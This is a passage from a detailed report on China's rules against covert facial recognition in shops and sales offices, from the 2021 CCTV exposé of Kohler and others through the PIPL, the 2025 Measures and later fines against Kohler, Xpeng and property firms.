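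These responses were quick compared with Guo's lawsuit, partly because they were prepared in advance. Reuters notes that big brands have been known to draft statements before the show in case it names them. A next-day apology is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed its practices. Market regulators still had to pursue Kohler, which they later fined.

Kohler's promise also did not cover the faces it had already captured, since taking down cameras does not delete data from a supplier's servers. Kohler insisted that it had saved no data, so it did not offer to delete any. Car owners got better remedies that week. Infiniti doubled the warranty on one of its models the day after the show, as Caixin reported, and Ford's Chinese joint venture offered free gearbox repairs. Owners who knew their car was faulty could claim a repair, but Kohler's visitors did not know whether they were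 in the database, and the company had no list of names it could use to contact them.

The response to face capture was also harder to check than the response to the apps that CCTV accused. By Tuesday afternoon Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo had removed two browsers and three job-search apps from their stores, which anyone with a phone could confirm, but customers had no similar way to check Kohler's response.

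### One night a year

Many viewers doubted that public shaming worked for long. One user of the social network Weibo, quoted by TechNode, suggested renaming the occasion "315 Apology Day". Rednet, a news outlet backed by the Hunan provincial government, warned that exposure usually brings brief attention before the problem returns, sometimes worse than before. It added that a single annual show can cover only a few cases.

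The numbers support Rednet's point about coverage. According to Sixth Tone, the galas from 2012 to 2019 exposed 14 cases involving online privacy or personal information, fewer than two a year. In 2020 alone, China's market regulator received more than 21.3 million consumer complaints of all kinds and recovered 4.4 billion yuan for consumers. Complaints can cover far more businesses than television can, but customers rarely know about covert face capture, so undercover reporters could find cases that complaints might miss.

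The show has kept its audience. *315全媒体舆情报告* (2025), by the media-monitoring firm Wisers, counted more than 1.33 million social media items and 530 million interactions between 1 and 16 March 2025. Attention peaked the day after the broadcast, as the companies replied and regulators announced their actions. This timing gives companies and regulators a strong reason to act within a day, but much less reason to continue in April, when few people are paying attention.

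### Who chose the targets

The three shops featured most prominently in coverage of the face-capture segment all sold foreign brands. The industry news site Biometric Update suggested in *Using nationalism to refocus facial recognition concerns in China* that the Communist Party might be steering public anger about facial recognition away from the state's own cameras and towards foreigners. It argued that the only domestic companies accused were three job sites, which had no shops to put cameras in. The Associated Press also observed that the show often highlights complaints against foreign brands.

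Biometric Update was wrong about the domestic companies. Global Times had reported within hours that the show accused both domestic and foreign businesses (*Popular TV show in China exposes illegal data collection*, 2021), and accounts from outside the state media support this. The broadcast criticised five foreign brands (Kohler, BMW, Max Mara, Ford and Infiniti), although the BMW dealer was Chinese-owned. Among domestic targets, it criticised four camera suppliers, three job sites, two browsers and four phone-cleaning apps, one of them from Tencent.

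Earlier shows had also targeted both foreign and Chinese companies. CCTV criticized Nike and Muji in 2017 and Volkswagen in 2018. Yicai Global's *China's 315 Consumer Rights TV Show Exposes Many Major Firms' Violations* (2019) reports that the 2019 show accused Chinese companies, including the marketing group BlueFocus. The 2020 show targeted the property developer Vanke and Burger King.

The charge that CCTV singled out foreign companies is harder to dismiss if it is limited to shops. CCTV said that more than 20 brands were using these systems, and Chinese chains such as Heytea had them too, yet the shops that became famous for it were foreign. The Chinese companies in the segment were mostly suppliers that few shoppers had heard of. Two explanations fit this list of targets. Editors may have preferred household names, since a story about Kohler draws more viewers than one about an obscure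 bathroom chain. Beijing may also see keeping biometric data away from foreign companies as responsible policy, according to Willy Lam, who studies Chinese politics at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and spoke to KEYT.

The three developers that Ningbo fined after the gala were subsidiaries of the Chinese groups Poly, Sunac and Greenland, so if officials aimed to spare Chinese businesses, they did not always do so.

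CCTV's omissions may reveal more about its editors than the nationality of the companies they named does. The programme did not mention the government's own surveillance cameras. Reuters noted that China's technology giants came through largely unscathed, in the middle of a government campaign against their anti-competitive behaviour. TechNode reported that many viewers were surprised not to see Tesla, which had faced a year of complaints about safety and sales practices. But an omission can have an innocent cause, such as a lack of usable footage, and CCTV, unlike a court, does not have to give reasons for its decisions.

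## The rules written between 2020 and 2025

Chinese lawmakers were already working on rules for biometric data when CCTV's reporters filmed the cameras in Kohler's showrooms. The national legislature had published a draft privacy law five months before the broadcast, and several cities and provinces were writing their own rules. The national rules that followed made covert face capture plainly illegal, but they left gaps for suppliers, smaller shops and the state.

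### City and provincial rules

Tianjin's legislature passed its regulation on 1 December 2020, days after Nanjing ordered sales offices in the city to remove cameras. The regulation took effect a month later, according to China Justice Observer's *Tianjin Bans the Collection of Facial Recognition Data* (2021). Xu and Huang (2020) concluded in *Chinese cities ban illegal collection of facial recognition data* that companies, public institutions and trade associations could no longer collect faces or fingerprints.

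That conclusion was probably too broad. The ban is part of a regulation on social credit, the system that records whether people and firms meet their legal and contractual obligations. Xu and Huang report that it applies to "market credit information providers", and the South China Morning Post links it to the use of biometric data as social credit information. A showroom that films visitors to prepare a quote does not compile credit records. Gu, the Tianjin resident who objected to face-only entry, won his case under a rule from the Supreme People's Court rather than his own city's regulation.

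China Justice Observer's *Guangdong Bans Collection of Personal Biometric Information* (2021) reports that Guangdong province adopted a similar social credit regulation on 18 March 2021. The broadcast had aired only three days earlier, too recently to have prompted the regulation. Hangzhou's proposed rule, still a draft when Zhang described it in December 2020, concerned property management, so it was closer to Gu's dispute than to Kohler's showrooms.

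### The 2021 court interpretation

On 28 July 2021, 135 days after the CCTV broadcast, the Supreme People's Court issued 16 articles telling judges how to decide civil cases about facial recognition. They took effect on 1 August. The court could move quickly partly because it was interpreting existing law. *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of the Law* (Mok, 2021) lists the statutes it interpreted, including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Consumer Rights Protection Law. All three were in force before the broadcast.

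The interpretation lists eight acts that infringe a person's rights, which Dentons' *China's Highest Court Clarifies Judicial Rules In Civil Disputes* (2021) sets out in full. Covert face capture involves at least two, because the shop conceals the purpose of the processing and fails to get separate consent, meaning consent to one specific use of data that is not bundled with other terms. Unlawfully passing the faces to another company is a third. A leak caused by poor security is also on the list, but a customer can now win without one. Lower courts had asked both Guo and Gu for evidence that someone had mishandled their data.

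Another of the eight acts is using facial recognition in malls, hotels, banks and similar places in breach of the law. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law* (2021) describes this rule as covering businesses that verify, recognise or analyse faces. Because the rule includes analysis, a shop should not be able to defend itself by saying it only estimated customers' age and mood. The rule is somewhat circular, though, because a judge must first find that the shop broke some other law. Garrigues' *China's Supreme People's Court sets rules for facial recognition technology* suggests that businesses in such places may therefore need a clear legal basis to use the technology at all.

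Consent to a face scan is invalid if a business makes its service conditional on a scan that the service does not need, bundles the scan with other permissions, or forces people to agree by other means, including disguised ones. This fixes a problem that the Hangzhou judgments had left for passholders at the safari park, because a customer who gave in at the gate can now argue that the consent was never valid.

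The court also required the business to prove that it got valid consent, disclosed its rules and had a lawful and necessary purpose. Dentons doubted that this would help plaintiffs much, because an interpretation cannot change the burden of proof that existing law places on them. In a case about a hidden camera, the customer would still have to persuade a judge that the shop had captured their face.

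Several smaller provisions address complaints that earlier plaintiffs had made. Before a case ends, judges can order a business to stop processing faces if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Plaintiffs can recover reasonable legal and investigation costs, as Gu did. Standard contract terms are void if they give a business unlimited, irrevocable or freely transferable rights over a person's face. CMS's *Chinese Supreme Court issues interpretation enhancing face information protection* (2021) connects this rule with the property industry's cameras and entry gates.

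Shoppers whom Kohler filmed before the broadcast could not use the interpretation because, as Garrigues points out, it does not apply to processing before 1 August 2021. They would have had to rely on the older laws alone.

The court was strengthening individuals' ability to sue over their privacy, which they had seldom used. Until then, the state had prosecuted people who traded in data far more often. *New rules to curb misuse of facial recognition tech* (Cao, 2021) reports that Chinese courts resolved 1,678 privacy cases in the five years to December 2020, or about 340 a year, and heard 10,059 criminal cases over personal information in the four years to June 2021, or about 2,500 a year.

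### What the PIPL added

The legislature adopted the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (PIPL; National People's Congress, 2021) on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Most of its duties fall on the processor, the organisation or person that decides why and how personal data are used. Three of its articles apply most directly to shops.

Article 28 classes biometric data as sensitive personal information. A processor may handle it only when necessary for a specific purpose, and under strict protection. Article 29 requires the person's separate consent. Under Article 26, an operator may install cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires it. The operator must put up prominent signs and may use the images only for public security, unless each person separately consents to another use.

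Under Article 26, consent allows an operator to use its images for another purpose, but it does not allow the operator to install the equipment for that purpose. Read literally, the article would bar a shop from installing facial recognition cameras purely for marketing, even if every customer agreed.

The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) allows businesses to process personal data without consent in some cases, such as when they need it to perform a contract. A showroom could hardly use that ground to film its visitors. Article 16 also bars it from turning away people who refuse to share data that the sale does not require.

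Article 24, which bars processors from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices, may matter more to home buyers. The Nanjing buyer who lost a discount after a face match could argue that the developer did this. The developer would probably reply that its staff made the decision and the software only supplied the evidence. The definition of automated decision-making could support either argument.

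A camera supplier's duties depend on whether it counts as a processor. If Ovopark only stored faces on a shop's instructions, it was what the law calls an entrusted party. Such a company has to keep the data secure, stay within the agreement and return or delete all the data when the contract ends, but the shop is responsible for getting consent. A supplier that pooled faces from several clients for its own purposes would itself become a processor and take on all of a processor's duties. An inspector has to look at a supplier's contracts and servers to tell which role it has.

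Under Article 69 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (PIPL, 2021), a processor that infringes someone's rights must pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Dentons had found this missing from the interpretation. The customer still has to show the infringement. Article 62 required the CAC to write special rules for facial recognition.

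### From the 2023 draft to the final text

The CAC published its draft on 8 August 2023, 21 months after the PIPL took effect, and gave the public until 7 September to comment. The draft had 25 articles (Cao, 2023, *Steps mulled to regulate facial recognition tech*). The final version, which the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in March 2025, has 20. The table compares the draft, as described in Conventus Law's *Facing the future*, with the final text, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025).

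| Subject | Draft, August 2023 | Final text, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Users of the technology and companies that supply it | Users only, with an exemption for research and algorithm training |
| Other ways to check identity | Businesses should prefer them where they work as well | Businesses must offer them where they work as well |
| Recognising people at a distance without their noticing | Only for national security, public safety or emergencies, and at the request of someone concerned | No specific rule |
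| Analysing race, religion, health or social class | Only with consent or on a statutory ground | No specific rule |
| Original face images | Users may not keep them unless anonymised | No specific ban, but faces must generally stay on the device |
| Security reviews | Every year | No fixed interval |
| Filing with the CAC | Above 10,000 people | From 100,000 people |

The biggest loss for shoppers was the draft's rule on recognising people at a distance, which came closer than any other provision to describing covert face capture and covered business venues as well as public places. The final text covers only "public spaces", which it does not define. A showroom that anyone can walk into probably qualifies, but a property developer could argue, as it could not have under the draft, that its sales office is private premises.

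The final rules were also less strict on suppliers than the draft. The draft applied to companies that provide facial recognition products and services, and it required their systems to meet the third level of China's graded network security scheme. The final rules dropped both provisions, although a recommended national standard still sets the same level for services to the public.

Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) attributes the changes to a wish to avoid excessive restraints and leave room for innovation. Gong and Luo's *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China* (2025) likewise describes an attempt to regulate the technology without stifling it. But the final text was not softer in every respect. Its rule about keeping face data on the device does not appear in Conventus Law's account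 of the draft, and it threatens the cloud subscriptions that most suppliers sell.

### What the 2025 Measures require

Much of the final text restates the PIPL in more detail. Article 4 requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and the method with the least impact on people's rights. How much this restricts a business depends on how regulators interpret "necessity". Baker McKenzie thinks practical value, such as greater convenience for customers, can be enough. Almost any system would pass under that interpretation, as one did in the Hangzhou courts. But it would leave the requirement to choose the least intrusive method with little effect, and the judges in the dictionary app case applied a stricter test.

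Article 5 requires a prominent and clear notice before any processing. The notice must give the processor's name and contact details, the purpose and method, how long the processor will keep the data, why the processing is necessary, how it may affect people and how they can exercise their rights. A sign that reads "facial recognition in use" is far from enough. Gong and Luo describe a case in which a property company had put up signs and display boards telling visitors that it would collect their facial data. The authority still found a violation, because the company had not clearly stated its true purpose, method and scope or obtained consent.

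Where a business relies on consent, Article 6 requires that consent to be separate, voluntary, informed and easy to withdraw. According to Baker McKenzie, the examples of consent in a non-binding national standard from 2022 include looking directly at a device, making a gesture and walking through a marked lane set aside for face collection. Entering an area that a camera covers may not be enough. The marked lane is a weak form of consent if the shop has no other entrance.

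Article 8 requires businesses to keep face data on the recognition device and not send it over the internet, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise or the person has given separate consent. This is the most specific technical limit in the Measures. It would prevent the arrangement CCTV found at Kohler, in which one branch could recognise someone who had visited another, unless customers had agreed to it.

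Article 9 requires a business to complete an impact assessment before putting the system into use. The business must examine whether its purpose is lawful and necessary, what harm a leak could do, and whether its safeguards match the risk. It must keep the report for three years but does not have to publish it. A business below the filing threshold does not have to send the report to anyone.

Article 10 forbids businesses from making face scans the only way to verify identity where another method would serve the same purpose. People who decline must get a reasonable and convenient alternative. Baker McKenzie sees this as extending the court's rule on housing compounds to almost all uses of facial recognition. The article's scope appears narrower than that, because Article 19 defines "identity verification" as a one-to-one comparison.

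A gate that reads a card and checks the holder's face against it clearly falls under Article 10. A gate that compares a visitor's face with every passholder's template performs one-to-many identification, so a theme park could claim that the article does not apply. Regulators may well reject this argument, since the visitor's experience is the same. Even if Article 10 does not apply, residents can rely on the court's interpretation, and a park visitor could use Article 16 of the PIPL.

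Article 13 repeats the public security condition for equipment in public places and adds that operators must reasonably limit the area where they collect faces. It also bans facial recognition devices in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms and toilets. Unlike Article 26 of the PIPL, it does not mention consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued guidelines clarifying regulations on safe application* summarises the CAC's explanation, which also limits such equipment to public safety purposes. But Gong and Luo's checklist for companies omits this condition, which suggests that some lawyers will tell businesses that notice and consent are enough.

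Article 15 requires a processor that stores the faces of 100,000 people to file with the CAC's provincial office within 30 working days. The filing includes the number of faces, the purpose, the security measures and the impact assessment. Because the duty falls on the processor, a supplier that only stores data for its clients may never have to file. If so, a thousand small chains could each store 50,000 faces with one cloud company, 50 million in total, and neither the chains nor the cloud company would have to file.

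The Measures contain no fines of their own. Article 18 refers regulators to other laws, chiefly the PIPL, whose maximum fines are much higher than those in consumer law. Article 17 gives anyone the right to complain about unlawful use and requires the agency to tell the complainant the outcome.

### A shop with four cameras

Suppose a clothes shop uses four cameras and a database of 30,000 visitors' face templates to tell staff when someone has been in before. The database labels them with numbers instead of names, but the Measures still apply because the system distinguishes one person from another. The shop could not call the templates anonymous either, because the PIPL requires that anonymous data make it impossible to identify anyone, and the shop keeps the templates to recognise people.

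The shop's first problem is Article 13, which requires facial recognition cameras in public places to be necessary for public security. Greeting returning customers does not meet that requirement, so if the shop is a public place, the project should not go ahead, even if customers would consent. Ordinary security cameras are fine because the Measures do not cover video that nobody turns into biometric data.

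If a regulator took the more lenient view that consent is enough, the shop would still have to satisfy Article 4. A loyalty card or phone number can identify a repeat customer far less intrusively. If many customers don't bother with cards, the shop has a reason to want facial recognition, but that hardly shows it is necessary.

Consent is also difficult to apply in practice, because the software has to scan a visitor's face and compare it with the database to find out whether that visitor has agreed. In doing so, it processes the faces of people who never agreed. The shop could avoid this by replacing its door cameras with a device that customers approach by choice, though it would then recognise only those who wanted to be recognised. It would also have to delete any of the 30,000 existing faces that it had collected without consent. It could not write to those people for permission, because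 it doesn't know who they are.

The shop's four cameras have to share templates so that a visitor enrolled by one can be recognised by the other three. Article 8 forbids sending face data out over the internet. The cameras could perhaps share templates over a closed network inside the building, but using a supplier's cloud service would require each customer's separate consent. The shop would also have to carry out an impact assessment, encrypt the data and control who can see them.

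The wording of Article 10 would not cover the shop, because it is not verifying anyone's identity one-to-one, but it still could not refuse to serve people who declined facial recognition. It also would not have to file with the CAC, because 30,000 is below the threshold of 100,000, though the 2023 draft would have required it to file. If the shop enrolled 100 new people a day, it would reach the threshold after 700 days. A company with four such branches would already have passed it if their visitors were mostly different people.

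This means the CAC would have no record of the shop. An inspector would have to find it through a complaint or a visit, and customers who haven't noticed the cameras won't complain.

### How long the rules took

The court interpretation came 135 days after the broadcast, sooner than the other national texts. The legislature adopted the PIPL after 158 days, and the CAC published its draft after 876. The final Measures appeared on 21 March 2025, after 1,467 days, or just over four years, and businesses did not have to comply with them until 1 June.

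Drafting accounts for only part of the delay. The CAC formally adopted the Measures on 30 September 2024, almost 13 months after the consultation closed, and then took nearly six more months to publish them. Article 62 had given it the task but set no deadline.

The delay did less harm than its length suggests. A shop that captured faces covertly in 2022 was already breaking the PIPL, so regulators could act without waiting for a dedicated text. Most of what the Measures added concerned filing, storage and the details of notices. Until the filing rule took effect, however, regulators lacked a way to find out who held large databases of faces, and the final rule was weaker than the CAC had first proposed.

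Not all of these texts resulted from the CCTV broadcast. The PIPL had been in the legislature's annual plans since 2019, according to NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. The October 2020 draft, translated in Creemers, Shi and Dudley's *Personal Information Protection Law (Draft)* (2020), already included the public security condition for cameras and the requirement of separate consent for sensitive data. Legislators would almost certainly have passed both provisions without the broadcast.

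The evidence that the broadcast influenced the court is stronger. Cao reported in 2021 that Yang Wanming, the court's vice-president, cited the stores "exposed in a television program in March" as an example of abuse when he presented the interpretation. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Facial Recognition Without Consent Is Illegal* (2021) reports that officials at the same press conference also criticized housing compounds for making face scans compulsory, a dispute that predated the broadcast. The broadcast probably made the interpretation more urgent and may have shaped its rule on malls and shops, but the court might have acted without it.

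### The exemption for research

Article 2 of the Measures exempts processing faces for research and development or for training algorithms. In the introduction to its translation, CSET calls this a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use" of the technology for these purposes. The draft's scope clause, as Conventus Law describes it, had no such exemption.

Baker McKenzie disagrees and thinks developers must still follow the PIPL despite the exemption. This seems the better reading, because the CAC cannot override a statute by issuing measures under it, and research is not among the PIPL's grounds for processing data without consent. A shop that passed its customers' facial data to a supplier for training would need their separate consent for the transfer. If the purpose changed, it would need their consent again.

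But CSET's concern remains partly justified. The exemption removes the two duties that the PIPL does not impose in the same form, which are to keep face data on the device and to file with the CAC once a company stores the faces of 100,000 people. These are also the duties that would most affect a large supplier. A company with millions of faces from shop cameras could say that it keeps them to improve its software, and the Measures would not require it to tell the CAC about the collection. Because the same database can be used to train an algorithm and to identify shoppers, inspectors would have to rely heavily on the company's account of its purpose.

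### Whether the rules bind the state

Foreign coverage of the 2023 draft focused on its exceptions for the authorities. CPO Magazine's *China's Draft Rules Would Force User Consent for Facial Recognition Technology* predicted that the draft would have little or no effect on government operations. South China Morning Post's *China to tighten the rules on use of facial recognition technology* reported that the draft allowed broad use for national security, including analysis of data on race and religion. Critics can therefore argue that China restrains companies while leaving the much larger system of state surveillance intact.

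The PIPL has a section on state bodies. Article 33 applies the law to them, Article 34 limits their data processing to what their legal duties require, and Article 35 obliges them to notify the people whose data they process. The 2025 Measures contain no general exemption for the state, and their ban on devices in toilets and changing rooms covers every organisation.

These duties are much weaker for the police than for a shop. State bodies do not need consent to perform their statutory duties. They can also skip notification where the law requires secrecy or where telling people would hinder their work, an exception that would cover much of what the police do with facial recognition. The October 2020 draft of the PIPL required state bodies to seek consent as well as notify people, with similar exceptions, but legislators dropped the consent requirement from the final law.

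The public security condition rules out most of a shop's reasons for recognising faces, but a police force can meet it by citing its ordinary duties. The operator must still show that the camera is necessary, but none of these texts sets a test for necessity, such as a crime rate or a judge's approval. The State Council's separate regulations on public security video systems, in force since April 2025, are also based on the premise that such cameras are legitimate.

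Other exceptions depend on rules that the state can write. Under Article 5 of the Measures, a processor can skip notice only where a law or an administrative regulation allows it. Article 8 sets the same condition for sending facial data off the device without the person's separate consent. Article 10 is looser because it allows exceptions under any other "national regulations" on identity verification, so a government department could perhaps keep face-only checks for a service by issuing its own rule.

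The reply is weakest on enforcement. A company that breaks the PIPL faces fines and can lose its licence. Under Article 68, when a state body breaks it, the body's superiors or a data protection agency order it to correct its conduct, and the officials responsible are disciplined. The police help to inspect facial recognition under the 2025 Measures, which their ministry helped to write. Citizens cannot use the court's 2021 interpretation to make up for this weak enforcement. China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues New Rules for Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) notes that the interpretation covers only disputes between parties of equal legal status. It also exempts lawful use in public places for public security.

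The critics are therefore right about the practical effect, but wrong if they mean that the law does not apply to the state at all. An official who used police cameras to look up a former partner would be breaking the PIPL, because the search would serve no statutory duty. A city that put facial recognition on every street corner for public security could defend each camera under the same law, and a resident who disagreed would have to complain to the authorities themselves.

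## Fines and orders against businesses

Market regulators used consumer law to fine businesses for covert face capture before China had a privacy law. A penalty decision records what officials found, which law the business broke and what it must pay. Officials can enter premises and demand records, so their findings are stronger evidence than sales claims or company apologies. But the decisions cover only businesses that officials inspected.

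### What 422 decisions contained

An academy of the Supreme People's Court posted Chu Xia's early survey of these decisions on its social media account. According to China Justice Observer's *Case Study* (2021), Chu searched a Wolters Kluwer legal database for "facial recognition" and found 422 penalty decisions, all from before the legislature adopted the PIPL. Twenty-nine of them (7%) concerned personal rights in property sales, and the offender in each was a developer.

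The figure of 422 counts documents that contain a search phrase, not businesses punished for misusing facial recognition. The results could include, for example, a decision against a building firm that faked its workers' attendance on a face-scanning clock. The search might miss a decision about "cameras that capture customers' faces" because the wording differs, and it would miss any decision that an agency never published or that the database had not collected. China Justice Observer describes only the 29 property cases, so the other 393 could include both cases about hidden cameras in shops and documents that mention the technology only in passing.

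The 29 are easier to interpret, but they are a minimum count. South China Morning Post's *Xpeng becomes China’s first smart EV maker to be fined* reports that market regulators fined dozens of developers in 2021. The city of Wuxi alone had found 16 cases by August, with fines totalling 1.6 million yuan, an average of 100,000 yuan each.

Most of the 29 developers had compared visitors' faces to settle commissions. Chu found four ways in which they had failed to inform people or get their consent:

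- Some told visitors nothing.
- Some put up a notice that they were collecting faces, but left out the purpose, method and scope.
- Some explained the method but not the real purpose or scope, and did not get consent.
- Some got consent without telling people the purpose, method and scope.

Article 29 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law requires collection to be necessary, but none of these objections concerns whether a developer needed to collect facial data. A developer could have concluded that it needed only a better sign and a consent form.

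In the China Justice Observer article, Guodong Du thought that no sensible buyer would agree to facial recognition if a sign honestly stated its purpose, because developers would have to admit that they wanted to identify keen buyers and charge them more. The decisions mostly gave commissions as the reason, so Du's description may be unfair to some developers. But few buyers would agree to the use of their faces to deny them an agent's discount either. Du predicted that such abuses would end if regulators strictly enforced the PIPL.

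### Ningbo and Kohler

The three Ningbo developers were among the first businesses fined after the broadcast. Feng reports that the city's market regulator fined them 250,000 yuan each (750,000 yuan in total) for collecting and using facial data without consent, in breach of consumer law. Biometric Update's *Chinese firms fined for facial recognition overuse, more city govts mull restrictions* mentions "a fine of 250,000 Yuan" for the three firms, which could mean that they shared one fine. But that article retells Feng's report, so it gives no independent reason to doubt that each firm was fined separately.

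Kohler's penalty decision is dated 26 July 2021, 133 days after the broadcast and two days before the Supreme People's Court issued its interpretation. MLex's *Plumbing-products maker Kohler fined in China over use of facial-recognition cameras* (2021) reports that Shanghai's market regulator fined the company 500,000 yuan for using the software in 222 stores. That count supports the news reports of hundreds of stores rather than thousands.

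The regulator also found that Kohler had collected 2.2 million pieces of facial data by 15 March, or about 9,900 per store. Kohler used the software to analyse customer flow and used the results to design its sales policies. These findings contradict the company's earlier denial that it had saved or analysed any data.

### Xpeng and the missing months

In December 2021 the market regulator in Shanghai's Xuhui district fined a subsidiary of the electric car maker Xpeng 100,000 yuan. *Xpeng Motors fined by Chinese watchdog for facial recognition breach* (Shen, 2021) reports that the company had put 22 facial recognition cameras in seven showrooms. The penalty document, summarised in China Justice Observer's *Chinese EV Maker Fined for Illegal Collection of 430,000 Facial Images*, records 431,623 photos from January to June. The regulator applied consumer law because the conduct predated the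 PIPL, which had taken effect about a month before news of the fine broke.

Xpeng used the cameras to count visitors and estimate their sex and age. Accounts of the decision include no accusation that it recognised returning customers, as CCTV had accused Kohler of doing. The regulator still fined it for collecting the photos without telling visitors or asking their permission, so counting visitors was no defence under consumer law once it involved storing their faces.

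Xpeng apologised and, according to Caixin Global's *Carmaker Xpeng Deletes 430,000 Photos for Misuse of Facial Recognition* (2021), admitted "unfamiliarity with certain laws". South China Morning Post also quotes it as denying that it had broken the law, but this is probably a translation problem. Global Times' *Xpeng apologizes for illegal collection of facial images after penalty* (2021) reports that the company denied only leaking personal information or using it illegally, which is compatible with apologising for collecting it.

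Sources conflict on when Xpeng removed the cameras. Global Times reports that Xpeng removed them on 18 March, before the regulator's inspection. Monika, in *XPeng apologizes for illegal collection of human face photos*, reports that the inspection took place on 18 March and that the cameras had already been removed. Both are probably translating the same Chinese sentence. In either version, Xpeng claimed to have removed the cameras within three days of the broadcast, but the penalty document counts photos up to June.

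If Xpeng is right, seven showrooms produced 431,623 photos in at most 77 days, or about 800 per showroom per day. Over the full six months, the rate would be about 340. Both rates are possible because one visitor can generate several photos, but the lower one is more plausible for a car showroom. Xpeng also had an interest in appearing to have acted before any inspection. The regulator's dates therefore deserve more weight, but they do not prove that the cameras were still running in June, because January to June could be the period the regulator examined rather than the period when the cameras ran.

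### One Chongqing case or two

The PIPL cases against property firms came later, from Chongqing in south-west China. MLex's *Illegal facial data collection results in fine for business* (2025) reports that a firm in the city's Dadukou district collected facial data for marketing. Under the PIPL and the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, the firm received a 10,000-yuan fine, a warning and an order to correct its conduct. The report is dated 9 June 2025, eight days after the 2025 Measures took effect.

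On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases, two of them about generative AI. The seventh concerned a Chongqing property company that had installed more than ten cameras in its offices and stored over 5,000 pieces of customers' facial data. It used the data to identify customers and match them with intermediaries for marketing. The company had not told customers the full truth about the collection or obtained their separate consent. The local CAC office ordered the company to correct its practices, warned it and fined it an unstated amount.

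The two reports could describe the same case. They share a city, an industry, a marketing purpose, the two legal bases and all three sanctions. But these similarities are limited evidence, because property firms commonly used the technology this way and regulators often combine those sanctions. Neither the number of faces nor the district can be compared, because MLex doesn't give the first and the CAC doesn't name the second.

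The dates suggest that the two reports describe separate cases. The CAC described its cases as recent, and the first involved a cyberattack in April 2026, whereas the Dadukou fine was already 15 months old. The evidence is not conclusive, so dividing the 10,000 yuan in one report by the 5,000 faces in the other would not reliably show that the company paid two yuan per face.

### Was it the first Article 26 case?

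In *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, the newsletter writer HexCode (2026) said the Chongqing case was the first publicly reported case they had seen that directly involved Article 26 of the PIPL, the public security rule for cameras in public places.

The CAC did not mention Article 26 in its account. It cited the PIPL as a whole and faulted the company for incomplete notice and missing consent, which would violate other articles of the law wherever the cameras were. It said the cameras were in the company's "office premises" but not whether these count as a public place. HexCode's reading is a reasonable interpretation of the facts, but the CAC did not state it.

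The Dadukou case, which MLex had reported more than a year before, is also an earlier candidate, because Article 26 probably covers it if it covers the 2026 case. Another candidate comes from Shanghai, where the authorities issued the first fine of a 2024 campaign after customers complained about facial recognition in a swimming pool's locker room (Biometric Update's *Shanghai cracks down on facial recognition use by businesses*). The campaign's guidelines resembled Article 26 in requiring that devices in public areas be necessary for public safety (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai curbs use of facial recognition in public spaces*, 2024), but it is unclear whether the fine rested on that article. HexCode claimed only to have seen no earlier case, which may be true but does not establish that there was none.

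*Chinese EV Maker Xpeng Is Fined for Facial Data Breach* (Wei, 2021) reports that You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, read the public security rule strictly and concluded that facial recognition equipment in shops is illegal. A penalty based on this reading would settle more than the Chongqing case, in which the CAC left open whether proper notice and consent would have been enough.

### How the fines compare with the legal limits

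Article 56 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law allows a regulator to fine a business between one and ten times its illegal gains. If there are no illegal gains, the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan. In serious cases, the regulator can also suspend the business or revoke its licence.

Kohler was fined exactly 500,000 yuan. MLex does not name the article applied, but the sum and the agency both fit, so Kohler almost certainly paid the maximum for a case without illegal gains. The regulator could have imposed a larger fine only by working out what Kohler had earned from the cameras. That is hard for a bathroom showroom but easier for a developer, which knows what each refused discount was worth. In Ningbo, the identical fines suggest that the regulator did not work out what each developer had gained.

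The PIPL allows higher fines, but it is in one respect more lenient on first offences. Under Article 66, a regulator normally starts by ordering a correction, issuing a warning and confiscating any illegal gains. It can add a fine of up to 1 million yuan if the business refuses to make the correction. In serious cases the limit rises to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, but only a provincial or national agency can impose such a fine. Managers can also be fined personally, up to 1 million yuan in serious cases.

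A shop that removes its cameras as soon as an inspector arrives may therefore escape a PIPL fine, unless the case is serious. Under consumer law, the regulator could fine it at once. When another law sets its own penalties, however, those apply instead of Article 56's, which may be one reason the later property cases came from the internet regulator.

| Business | Legal basis | Fine (yuan) | Share of limit | Yuan per face record |
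|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ningbo developers, 2021 | Consumer law | 250,000 each | 50% | Unknown |
| Kohler, July 2021 | Consumer law (inferred) | 500,000 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Xpeng, December 2021 | Consumer law | 100,000 | 20% | 0.23 |
| Dadukou property firm, 2025 | PIPL and network data rules | 10,000 | 1% of the PIPL's lower limit | Unknown |
| Chongqing property firm, 2026 notice | PIPL and network data rules | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |

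The consumer law percentages assume that the regulators found no illegal gains.

Kohler and Xpeng paid almost the same amount per face record, but this does not show that regulators charge a fixed price. Kohler's fine of 500,000 yuan was the maximum, so it would have paid the same for 22 million records, or about 0.02 yuan each. One person can also generate several records. If each Kohler visitor generated three, as CCTV's reporter did in two minutes, the fine came to about 0.68 yuan per visitor.

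If the PIPL had applied and the regulator had treated the case as serious, the 50-million-yuan limit would have allowed a fine of nearly 23 yuan per record, and the turnover limit might have allowed more.

Regulators do impose fines in the PIPL's upper range. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reports that Ctrip, a travel company, was fined 10 million yuan for illegally sending personal data abroad. That is 20 times Kohler's fine and 1,000 times the one in Dadukou. It exceeds the maximum for the lower range, so the regulator must have treated the case as serious. The Dadukou fine may have been small because the database was small, but a district office could not have imposed an upper-range fine in any case.

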